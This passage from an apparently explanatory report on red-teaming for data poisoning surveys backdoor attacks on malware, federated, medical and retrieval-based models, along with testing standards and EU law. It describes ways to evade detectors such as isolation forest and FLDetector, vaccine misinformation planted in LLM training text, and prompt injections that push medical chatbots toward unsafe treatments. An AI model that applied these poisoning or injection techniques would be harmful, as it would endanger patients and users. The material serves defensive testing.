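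The limits on editing a file depend on its format. For Android apps, Severi and colleagues only added entries to the manifest, the file that lists the hardware and permissions an app needs, because removing an entry could break the app. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the classifier still caught 42.9% of the Android malware carrying the trigger, on average. For PDF files, bugs in the editing software reduced the number of usable features from 35 to 30.

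Defences borrowed from image research also worked poorly. One, spectral signatures, looks for a direction in the data along which poisoned examples stand out. Against one version of the attack, it removed 962 of the 6,000 poisoned programs (16%) and 45,000 of about 300,000 clean, harmless ones (15%), which is hardly better than discarding programs at random.

Isolation forest, a general method for finding anomalies, removed all 6,000 poisoned programs when the attacker chose each trigger value separately, which produced unusual combinations. It removed only 204 when the attacker copied combinations common in harmless programs. The method also had to be limited to the 32 most important features, because it found only about 1% of the poisoned programs when it used every feature.

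Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested similar triggers on two collections of Windows programs, from 2018 and 2024. They put the trigger in harmless programs chosen either at random or because they resembled malware. The table shows success rates for a trigger made of rare values, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Harmless programs that carried the trigger | 2018 collection | 2024 collection |
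|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 77.7% | 15.7% |
| Chosen to resemble malware | 97.9% | 99.1% |

A team that tested only random programs would have concluded that the newer data made the classifier much safer. Isolation forest found all the poison in these tests, but triggers with less unusual values could evade it. On the 2018 collection, one such trigger succeeded 93.7% of the time, while isolation forest found only 6.3% of its poison. The researchers never built the altered files, so these rates don't show how well the attacks would work with real malware.

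TrojAI's security rounds also restricted what the poison could change. For PDF files, the evaluators kept only altered feature values that corresponded to a valid document. This is a weaker check than a sandbox, since a valid document may no longer do what the attacker wants. In another round, the models identified which packer (a tool that compresses or disguises programs) had produced a piece of malware. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes in the file.

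For network traffic, the evaluators turned the first 784 bytes of each session into a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image and trained ordinary image classifiers to recognise botnets. The trigger could change only the payload, the part of a packet that carries its content, so that the headers remained valid. In a later round, they also randomised the network addresses, because a model could otherwise learn particular addresses instead of the traffic. An attacker may be able to add to the traffic but not replace what is already there. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which studies intrusion detection, treats addition and replacement as separate kinds of trigger.

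### Budgets and plausibility

The work involved in a poison budget of 1% depends on the kind of data. The recycling firm's budget was 500 photographs, which one person could edit in a few days. For Severi and colleagues it was 6,000 programs, each of which had to keep working after the change. The table compares what a tester has to specify.

| Data type | Trigger | Success | Unit of the poison budget | Plausibility check |
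|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Patch, or colour filter over the whole picture | Model gives the attacker's class | Images | Could the patch or filter occur, and would a reviewer accept the label? |
| Object detection | Patch on an object or in the background | Box disappears, appears, moves or changes name | Images and altered boxes | Could the patch be in the scene, and would the changed boxes look like ordinary mistakes? |
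| Text | Word, phrase or topic | Model gives a chosen label or text, or changes its answer in a chosen way | Documents and tokens | Does the text read naturally and pass the filters? |
| Control tasks | Altered sensor reading, or an arrangement of the surroundings | Agent seeks an outcome it should avoid | Share of training experience with the altered reward | Could the trigger occur without tampering with the sensors? |
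| Malware | Feature values or added bytes | Malware passes as harmless | Files | Does the altered file still run, behave as before and keep its label? |
| Network traffic | Bytes in the payload | Botnet traffic passes as normal | Sessions | Are the packets still valid? |

### How far detection methods carry over

Reese and colleagues conclude that detection techniques that work well in one domain often fail in another, and that TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. In trigger inversion, for example, the search can change an image's pixel values in small steps, but it can't change words this way because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "car".

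PICCOLO solves this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually. But the search can end on a blend of many words that matches no real one. Another method, DBS, gradually sharpens the probabilities until one word dominates. PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, so the idea carried over to text, but only after researchers redesigned the search.

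Weight analysis should be easier to transfer, because every neural network has weights. The table gives AUC scores for four such methods. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a dash means no reported score. The first method uses summary statistics of the weights, the second uses a linear classifier on the weights themselves, and the third uses histograms of the weights and related values. The fourth examines how the weights would change in response to suspected triggers.

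| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Histograms | Response to suspected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.88 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | – | 0.51 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – | – |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.67 | 0.91 |
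| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |
| Random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | – | – |

These scores show that the same general method can work on images, text and control tasks. But the teams trained classifiers on example models for each task, so the scores aren't evidence that a finished detector can move between domains.

The scores also suggest that the type of data only partly explains the failures. The linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 in an object detection round with two model designs and one dataset to 0.52 in a second round with more of both. On PDF malware, scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on the method. Isolating the effect of the data type would require keeping the model design, the number of example models and the strength of the backdoors as similar as possible. TrojAI changed several of these at once between rounds, so the evaluators' conclusion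 is a reasonable summary of their experience but not the result of a controlled experiment.

A shared format isn't enough for a test to work well in a new domain. The network traffic models were image classifiers, but the detector based on weight statistics scored only 0.72 on them, and another team's detector scored 0.71.

The best evidence for transfer comes from closely related tasks. The detector for game-playing agents did well without tuning when moved from LavaWorld to the grid with random lava. It measures how each part of the agent's view influences its decisions. Seeing lava makes a clean agent less likely to move towards it, but had no such effect on the poisoned agent in the team's example. Lava was the danger in both grids, however, so this result is weak evidence that the detector would work on the simulated car.

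A detector that assumes less about the trigger is more general but may miss more. Two related methods from TrojAI, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, make small changes to an input and reject it if the model responds unusually. They work with any kind of data, but identify poisoned inputs more accurately when the defender makes assumptions about the trigger, for instance that it is a colour filter rather than a polygon.

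Published research offers limited help to defenders who work with data other than images. Abad and colleagues found that tests relied on small image datasets and that most used simple visible patches as triggers. Nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work on a finished model. Fewer than 5% clean the data before training or combine methods from different stages, although a security firm that trains on files from strangers would have good reason to check them first.

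## When the attacker changes: federated learning, medicine and retrieval

Testers have to rewrite the threat model for federated learning, medicine and retrieval before making any poison. The recycling firm's red team could state its poison budget as a number of photographs because the firm kept all its training data in one place. When a phone keyboard learns from its users, the training data is spread across their phones. In a hospital, an attack's success rate doesn't measure how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. A chatbot that looks things up can repeat a false document without being trained on it.

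### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one model together without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the change in the parameters, called an update. Google's Gboard keyboard learns to predict the next word this way. In the simplest version, the server averages the updates:

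*θₜ₊₁* = *θₜ* + *η* (1/*n*) Σ *uₖ*,

where *θₜ* is the model after round *t*, *uₖ* is the update from client *k*, *n* is the number of clients in the round and *η* is the server's learning rate.

In federated learning, the attacker controls clients, so his budget is a share of the clients, not of the records. If he can only change the data on a device, the device still computes its update correctly from that data. An attacker who breaks into the software can send any update, which is called model poisoning. With plain averaging, a single huge update can ruin the model.

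Researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could realistically control. Studies of attacks that lower overall accuracy had commonly assumed 20% to 50%. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that such shares make no sense for a large phone app. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Buying them at $25 each would cost more than $6 billion, and an attacker who could take over that many existing phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords. The researchers put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who changes data and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices.

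They then tested these shares on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Purchase (shopping records), simulating 1,000 to 34,000 clients and selecting 25 to 50 in each round. The table shows the accuracy in per cent with plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
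| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

For FEMNIST, the paper also gives a second set of figures, in which poisoned data lowers accuracy by about 5 points and poisoned updates lower it by about 2. The model remains usable under either set. Norm-bounding, a simple defence that shrinks any update exceeding a fixed length, kept the drop to 1 point or less at these shares, and more elaborate defences did no better.

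The attacks on data also depended on a second budget, the number of examples on each device. In the tests with plain averaging, a compromised FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 poisoned examples, while an honest one had about 20. When the researchers limited the attacker to 100 times the honest amount, the damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible. A test plan for federated learning therefore needs to specify both budgets.

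Much of the protection comes from chance. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% are compromised, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. But Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, with plain averaging, a poisoned update from one selected client is enough to stop the model learning. They measure damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches with and without the attack, so a model that does well for 199 rounds and collapses in the next would count as almost unharmed. This measure is fair if the server keeps earlier versions of the model and notices the collapse, and a red team should check both.

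The argument for low shares also assumes that the operator can stop people from registering millions of fake devices, and it concerns phones. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single compromised hospital is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could control a hospital's systems for long, and they found that poisoned data alone had no effect in federations of this kind. But they studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, which a backdoor or an error on one rare disease could leave unchanged.

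Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe a hypothetical case in which one compromised hospital teaches a shared pathology classifier to miss a rare cancer. *Secure yet fragile*, a 2026 study of federated medical imaging, provides experimental evidence for backdoors. With plain averaging, success rates reached 99.93% on one image collection and 100% on another. A different training method, FedPer, held the rate to 0% on one collection but was highly vulnerable on another. For a backdoor test on phones, it is sensible to use the low shares of compromised devices that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, since these follow from the cost of controlling devices, but their finding that the damage is small does not carry over to such a test.

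### Fifty defence papers

A federated test can mislead in ways other than its choice of attacker. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and identified six pitfalls in how researchers had tested them. Two of the team had also worked on the 2021 study, so the review is more an extension of that study's argument than an independent check on it. The team then repeated tests under changed conditions, mostly with 20% of clients malicious.

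| Pitfall | How common in the 50 papers | Example from the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | About 30% relied on MNIST digits | With one defence, an attack cost less than 1% on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | Accuracy under attack was 80% with fairly similar clients and 59% with very different ones |
| Slow training method | About 40% | An attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% with a slow method, and from 98% to 96% with a fast one |
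| Small federation only | 76% did not test large fleets of devices | On a dataset with 342,477 users, small shares of attackers had no effect even with plain averaging |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | An attack designed against one detector got malicious clients past it in 30 of 32 combinations of settings |
| Average accuracy only | 96% gave no results for individual clients | A model with 48% overall accuracy averaged only 27% across classes |

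These pitfalls bias results in different directions. An easy dataset or a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. A slow training method exaggerates the danger because it gives the attacker more rounds in which to do damage. A small federation in which a fifth of the clients are malicious can also exaggerate it. A reader who knows only that a test was flawed therefore can't tell whether the true risk is higher or lower than reported.

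The researchers chose three defences that work in different ways. Trimmed mean, the defence in the first two rows of the table, sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. It struggled when clients' data differed widely, because honest updates were so spread out that a malicious one could fall within their range.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates keep differing from the prediction. It caught every malicious client on two simple image sets but none on FEMNIST. In the attack in the fifth row, malicious clients sent updates close to the detector's predictions. In one combination of settings, this also led FLDetector to remove 62% of the honest clients.

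FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training and later uses them to estimate what training would have produced without the attackers, so clients repeat less work. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%, but it ended 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, retraining with the honest clients gave about 80% accuracy, against 76% with FedRecover, for the same amount of communication. A defence paper that left out the comparison with retraining would make the repair look more useful than it is.

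Khan and colleagues used 20% malicious clients to match the earlier papers, although the 2021 study had called such shares impractical for phones. Their results therefore show that the defences were less robust than claimed under the conditions their inventors had chosen, but not that phone keyboards are in danger. Results on the large dataset in the fourth row, made from posts on the programming site Stack Overflow, suggest that they are not. The paper gives the share of malicious clients below which the attack had no effect as 5% in one passage and 2% in another, both far above 0.1%.

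The last row of the table matters most for medicine. The researchers removed 90% of the training images from every class but one, which left that class with ten times as many as any other. An attack then lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%. It didn't fall further mainly because the large class held up fairly well. The average of the classes' accuracies fell more, from 52% to 27%. If the small classes were rare diseases, the overall figure would hide most of the patients the attack had put at risk.

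### Poisoned medical models

A medical system has more kinds of insider than a recycling firm. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, records clerks and research coordinators, who all add data as part of their jobs. They reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a healthcare model, however large the dataset. That claim is too general, because one of the image attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested grew weaker as the amount of clean data increased, even though the amount of poison increased too. Abtahi and colleagues also estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack. They rate their confidence in each of their eight scenarios as medium or low.

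An outsider can get text into a medical language model's training data through the web. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025) by adding AI-generated false medical articles to a copy of the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Tangermann quotes the main result in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content from the resulting model by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

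The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, which the researchers had not expected, according to NYU Langone, where they work. These benchmarks are largely exam questions with fixed answers, and a model can answer those correctly but still give bad advice on vaccines in its own words. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that tests of reasoning through a whole case would be more likely to expose the poisoning, which is plausible, but they do not test it.

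The size of the effect depends on whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, a relative increase of 4.8% would bring the rate to about 21%, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would bring it to nearly 25%. Carew, in a short digest for physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, so chance would produce a difference this large fairly rarely, but not rarely enough to make repeating the study unnecessary. He also points out that the study used only one training dataset.

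The researchers also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. Before using the filter, a hospital would also need to know how often it flags correct advice.

The study mainly measures the effect of poisoned text once it is in the training set. The researchers showed how someone could hide a false article in the invisible code of a web page, using a fabricated paper on the safety of brain surgery without anaesthetic as their example. But they produced the measured increase by placing text in the training set themselves, so the $5 covers making the poisoned text and not getting it past a developer's filters.

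### Harms of different severity

A single rate of harmful content counts advice that would cause a day's nausea the same as advice that could kill. Two recent studies separated mild harm from severe harm, though both gave models misleading material during use rather than poisoning their training data.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models and inserted hidden instructions to recommend unsafe treatments. According to *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, a trade-press report, five board-certified clinicians agreed in advance on a harm level for each of 12 scenarios, based on the clinical consequences, whether the harm was reversible and whether regulators had ruled the treatment out. The attack succeeded in 94.4% of all trials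 and in 91.7% of those at the highest harm level, which included giving thalidomide in pregnancy. The average was a good guide to the worst cases here, but only the breakdown by harm level could show that.

In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a 14-member panel from seven countries, including clinicians, clinical students and researchers, graded the models' written responses. They scored separately whether the final answer was right, whether the model had used the misinformation and how much harm the response could do. Of 89 reviewed tasks, 34 (38.2%) combined a wrong answer, clear use of the misinformation and potential for serious harm. Another 46.1% had wrong answers with low or moderate potential for harm. Counting only wrong answers would have given a rate of about 84%, without showing that more than half of these cases were in the less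 harmful group.

Grading scenarios in advance takes less of the clinicians' time than grading responses, and it lets a team set the levels before it knows the results. But grading responses can distinguish a model that recommends a dangerous drug outright from one that mentions it with a warning.

A hypothetical test shows how much an overall rate can hide. A red team asks a medical assistant 300 questions, 100 at each of three levels of harm, and counts the wrong answers caused by each of two attacks.

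| Harm if the patient followed the wrong answer | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Serious | 5 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Life-threatening | 1 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Overall success rate | 20% | 20% |

The team could combine the levels in a weighted score,

*H* = Σ *wₛ* *rₛ*,

where *rₛ* is the success rate at level *s* and *wₛ* is the weight given to that level. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, attack B scores a little more than twice as high as attack A. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, it scores about 19 times as high. The choice of weights is a medical and ethical judgement, so the report should give the three rates and let readers apply their own. The most serious level also needs enough questions, because it takes about 300 without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

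Harm also depends on what people or other programs do with an answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured this outside medicine. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as Berlin being the capital of France, and trained matching models on true ones. Each model then played a guessing game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cards contained the capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cards.

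When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained models did. Part of this gap arises because the game's rule can correct one wrong answer in seven. The models could also make other errors. With Gemma-2-9B, the false capital came up 10.3 points more often, but the share of correct choices fell by 26.4 points, so a tester who counted only the attacker's chosen answer would have missed most of the damage. A hospital would face the same problem if false information about one drug also disturbed the model's advice on others.

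The matched models were important to the result because even truthful training can lower a model's score. In a separate experiment, a model trained on false statements about the spleen lost 8 points on a test of general knowledge, but a model given the same amount of truthful training lost nearly as much. The falsehoods accounted for only about 0.2 points of the loss.

### Documents and memory

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program compares the question with a collection of passages and gives the closest few to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Some agents also keep notes between sessions and search those in the same way. An attacker who can add a passage or a note doesn't need access to training to poison the system.

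The poisoned passage has to rank high enough to reach the model, and then it has to change the answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that many later studies use for comparison, as combining these two aims. The aims correspond to entry and effect in a test of training data, and a team can measure them separately.

*Divide and Doubt* (2026) shows how researchers set up such a comparison. They used two collections of Wikipedia passages, one with 5,233,329 and the other with 2,681,468, and added poisoned passages written for particular questions. They removed and altered nothing else. Every attack faced the same clean passages, and the main comparison also held the questions, false answers, search program and number of poisoned passages constant. To measure entry, they used

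poison retrieval recall = poisoned passages among the top *K* results / *B*,

where *B* is the number of poisoned passages planted for the question and *K* is the number of results the search returns. If *B* is larger than *K*, even a perfect attack can't reach 1. With ten planted passages and five results, for example, the highest possible score is 0.5.

The attacker's budget should therefore be measured in poisoned passages per question, since their share of the collection would be misleading. Five passages among 5.2 million are about 0.0001%, but if they fill all five search results, the model receives no other passages. Doubling the collection protects the chatbot only if some of the new passages match the question better than the poisoned ones do.

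Poisoning tests in medicine also have to check that the poison would pass for real evidence. The supplement to *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) includes a benchmark that contains false evidence and faulty chains of reasoning. Programs check the format and confirm that each piece of evidence still concerns the right clinical subject. AI judges filter the results, and medical reviewers validate the benchmark independently. One group of passages gives outdated guidance, which is a realistic threat because a document collection can contain old guidelines even if no attacker planted them.

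*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example of how small the changes can be. The researchers rewrote a normal chest X-ray report to mention a slightly enlarged heart and other mild abnormalities. Nothing in the new text looks wrong, so a reviewer would need the X-ray to notice the change.

Researchers disagree about whether to call these attacks poisoning. The retrieval survey counts any malicious file or memory planted before the search as "knowledge poisoning", because it can affect many questions or sessions. Goh and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks made before a model goes into use. They class instructions hidden in clinical notes or imported documents as prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text it was given to read as a command. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications,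 Part II* makes a similar distinction, and describes injection as often the more pressing risk for tools already in use. NIST's definition of data poisoning requires control of training data, so it would also exclude a document that the model only reads.

The labels overlap because one is based on where the malicious text is stored and the other on when it acts and what it tells the model to do. A filter that searches for commands would miss a leaflet that only gives the wrong dose, and fact-checking would miss a note telling the model to ignore its rules if the note contains no false statement. *Divide and Doubt* includes attacks of both types in its comparison. Whichever label the team prefers, a test plan is clearer if it records whether the planted text contains a falsehood or a command, and how long it stays in the system.

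Poison is usually easier to remove from a retrieval system than from a trained model, since the owner can delete the document and the next search will not find it. Correcting a trained model may only appear to work. Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned models further on the true capitals, after which the models answered direct questions correctly but their decisions in the game were not corrected. Deletion can also fail if an agent has copied the false claim into its notes. A red team should delete the planted document, ask the same questions again and search the agent's memory for anything derived from it.

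### One exercise with three attackers

Suppose a company makes an assistant that warns people when two medicines are dangerous together. The example and its figures are invented. The red team wants to know whether an attacker could suppress the warning for one pair of medicines. It tests three versions of the assistant. One learns from data on users' phones through federated learning, one learns from pharmacists' notes, and one looks up information in leaflets.

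Several fields of the test plan stay the same, and the rest need new entries. In every test, the attacker's goal is a missing warning. The team asks the same 600 questions, half about the target pair and half about other medicines, and counts missing warnings in the same way. Pharmacists who do not know which version of the system produced an answer grade its potential harm on the same scale. Every test also has a clean control, although the team has to build it differently each time.

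| Field | Learns from phones | Learns from pharmacists' notes | Looks up leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who controls users' phones | A dishonest pharmacist | An outsider who can submit leaflets |
| Access | Data on those phones, but not the app's software | Notes and the advice recorded in them | Text of new leaflets |
| Budget | 200 of 200,000 phones, with at most 50 examples each | 200 of 40,000 notes | 3 passages among 60,000 |
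| Clean control | Same training with the 200 phones honest | Same training with the 200 notes corrected | Same assistant without the 3 passages |
| What to repeat | Whole training runs, with different phones selected | Whole training runs | Questions in different wordings, with no training |
| What defenders can inspect | Updates, but not the data behind them | The notes | The leaflets and a log of which ones the search returned |
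| Clean-up to test | Exclude the phones and return to an earlier model | Remove the notes and retrain | Delete the leaflets and check stored notes |

Two of the budgets are 200, but they involve different amounts of work and influence. The pharmacist's 200 notes are all in the training set. The 200 phones are 0.1% of the total, and if the server selects 50 phones per round, only about 5% of rounds will include any of them, or about 49 rounds in 1,000. If a team simulated only 1,000 phones to save computing power, 0.1% would be a single phone, and the result would depend heavily on when the server selected it.

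The leaflet test needs no model training, so the team can finish it first and try many more wordings. If the team finds that three passages suppress the warning, the company can restrict who may submit leaflets and repeat the test the same day. For each of the other two versions, the team would need new training runs to check whether a fix had worked.

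## What standards fix and what they leave to the tester

The company with the medicine assistant can repeat its own tests, but an outsider could not tell whether a competitor had tested its product as hard. For many products, a published standard solves this problem. The European standard for bicycle helmets, for example, specifies how a laboratory drops the helmet, what it lands on and how hard a jolt may reach the head. A standard that did the same for poisoning would need an agreed vocabulary, a process (the steps to follow and the records to keep), the content of the test, and a pass mark. Existing documents deal mainly with vocabulary and process.

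### Vocabularies and catalogues

NIST's taxonomy, the source of most threat-model terms, also gives each type of attack a number. Backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023 and targeted poisoning is NISTAML.024. If a team puts the number in its report, readers don't have to guess what it meant by "trojan". But clean-label poisoning has one number listed under both availability and integrity, so the report still has to state the attacker's goal.

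The taxonomy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on what the system is for. They list public benchmarks for jailbreaks and prompt injection but none for poisoning. They describe results in this field as "routinely incomparable", attribute this to a lack of reliable benchmarks, and call for standard ones.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, an online catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It has entries for poisoning training data and for publishing poisoned datasets, and its case studies include Tay and VirusTotal. A red team can use ATLAS to plan an attack from first access to final damage, then record which entries it imitated. The team still has to decide how much poison to use and what counts as success.

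OWASP, an open community for software security, comes closer to describing a test. Its 2025 red-teaming guide for generative AI divides the work into testing the model, its implementation, the surrounding infrastructure and behaviour in use. Its separate AI testing guide includes a test for poisoned training sets. Both guides are useful to a team that doesn't know where to begin, but they are voluntary, and two teams that start from the same guide may choose different triggers and budgets.

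### The international series on testing AI

The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, is producing a series on testing, numbered 42119. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an older series on software testing to AI. The tester begins with the risks of a particular system and chooses tests to suit them. The final draft has sections on testing data quality and testing models, and an example risk assessment, but none of its headings mentions poisoning.

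If a company lists a dishonest contractor among its risks, it would therefore have to plan a test for that risk and document the result. Otherwise, it could follow the same standard without ever testing for poisoning.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red teaming. The committee registered the project in April 2025, and in August 2026 the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage. The planned scope includes definitions, ways to identify risks and attack routes, methods for planning and running an exercise, procedures for reporting the findings, and advice on fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. The life-cycle advice could help poisoning tests in particular, because red teams often arrive after the company has collected its data and trained the model.

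ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* concerns chatbots and other systems that take text and return text. In June 2026 it was at the same stage, although a working group had prepared a draft. The original proposal limits red teaming to attacks by prompt, because governments and companies mostly red team that way, and explicitly excludes data poisoning.

The ISO/IEC proposal also promises consistent methods and comparable results, but excludes quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. These aims are hard to reconcile, because one team could try 12 prompts and another 1,200, and both would meet the standard. A system that resisted all 12 might still fail on almost a quarter of such prompts.

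### One text for every technology

Part 7 is to be "technology-agnostic", so the same guidance has to suit an image classifier, a chatbot and a malware detector. Such guidance won't go out of date whenever a new kind of model appears, and a company with several kinds of system can use one procedure for all of them. Part 7 can require a written threat model, rules of engagement, a clean control and a report that states the poison budget.

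But a standard can hardly set the poisoning budget. If a standard required the tester to poison 1% of the data, that would mean 500 photographs for the recycling firm and 6,000 altered programs that still ran for Severi and colleagues' malware classifier. The Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 1% of its clients would be ten million phones. For a language model trained on 260 billion tokens, 1% would be 2.6 billion tokens of poison, although about 420,000 were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor.

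The committee could use a more general unit, such as the attacker's money. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M's images on the day of its release. However, the price of lapsed domains changes, and a budget is a poor measure for a contractor whom the victim pays to supply data. Working hours have a similar problem, since an attacker who writes poison with a language model needs far fewer than one who edits photographs by hand.

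A trigger is no easier to specify, because its form depends on the type of data. A five-by-five-pixel patch has no equivalent in a pharmacist's notes, and a rare phrase has none in a robot's sensor readings. The committee could define success for every technology as "the behaviour the attacker intended", but the tester would still have to decide how to recognise that behaviour, how many tries to allow and whether a partly wrong answer counts.

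A general standard is therefore better suited to listing questions that a report must answer than to setting values for the test. It could require the report to state how many examples the attacker altered, out of how many, and how the attacker got access to them. Any red team can answer these questions, and a reader can then judge whether the assumptions about the attacker suit the system. The reader still can't conclude that two teams faced equally difficult tests.

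### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and many medical devices. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, which the Act describes as attacks that try to manipulate the training data.

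A red team would need a different measurement for each of these verbs. It can test prevention by counting how many poisoned examples get through the firm's checks, and detection by finding out whether anyone notices them. To test whether the firm can resolve an attack, the red team would ask the firm to remove the poison, and would then try the trigger again. An attack success rate on its own mainly measures what happens after prevention has failed.

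The Act does not prescribe a test method. Under Article 15(2), the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. That paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, the part of Article 15 that covers data poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, compares the Act's terms with those of machine-learning research and is meant to inform the work on benchmarks and measurement. The Commission only has to encourage benchmarks, not produce them, so the standards bodies are largely responsible for the details.

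These bodies are late, and the European Union has postponed the legal duties for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Those for systems embedded in products start on 2 August 2028. National Law Review puts medical devices and machinery in the embedded group. If the medicine assistant counted as a high-risk medical device, its makers would have until August 2028. The recycling firm's classifier probably isn't high-risk.

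The European standard closest to a poisoning test is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, a draft that supports the security part of Article 15. CEN-CENELEC released it for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in January 2027. In Germany, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gave the public until 15 July to comment. Following the standard would create a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal has listed it.

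The draft has about two pages of measures against data poisoning, arranged under the five verbs of Article 15. It also has clauses on poisoning resistance testing, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. But the testing requirements fill about three pages in total, and those on poisoning take up less than one, which is too little space for a detailed protocol for each kind of data.

A single limit on attack success would also fit badly with the draft's introduction, which ties the right level of security to a system's purpose and surroundings. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, CEN-CENELEC would let a developer use another and justify it in the technical documentation, so two developers could both comply after running quite different tests.

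The draft also defines data poisoning more broadly than NIST does, because it includes poisoning data that a system retrieves while in use. Planting false leaflets for the medicine assistant would therefore count as a poisoning test under the European draft but not under NIST's taxonomy. Two companies' counts of "poisoning tests" may not be comparable if they used different definitions.

It is also unclear whom the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers. A stranger who buys a lapsed domain clearly fits. The recycling firm's contractor had permission to submit photographs, though not to corrupt them, and a dishonest employee is hardly a third party. A company that read the phrase narrowly might test only against outsiders and miss the people with the easiest access to its data.

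ETSI, the EU's standards body for telecommunications, has already completed another European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning among the risks the standard addresses. Such a baseline can require a company to protect its training data and test its systems, but the company can meet it without knowing the attack success rate against those systems.

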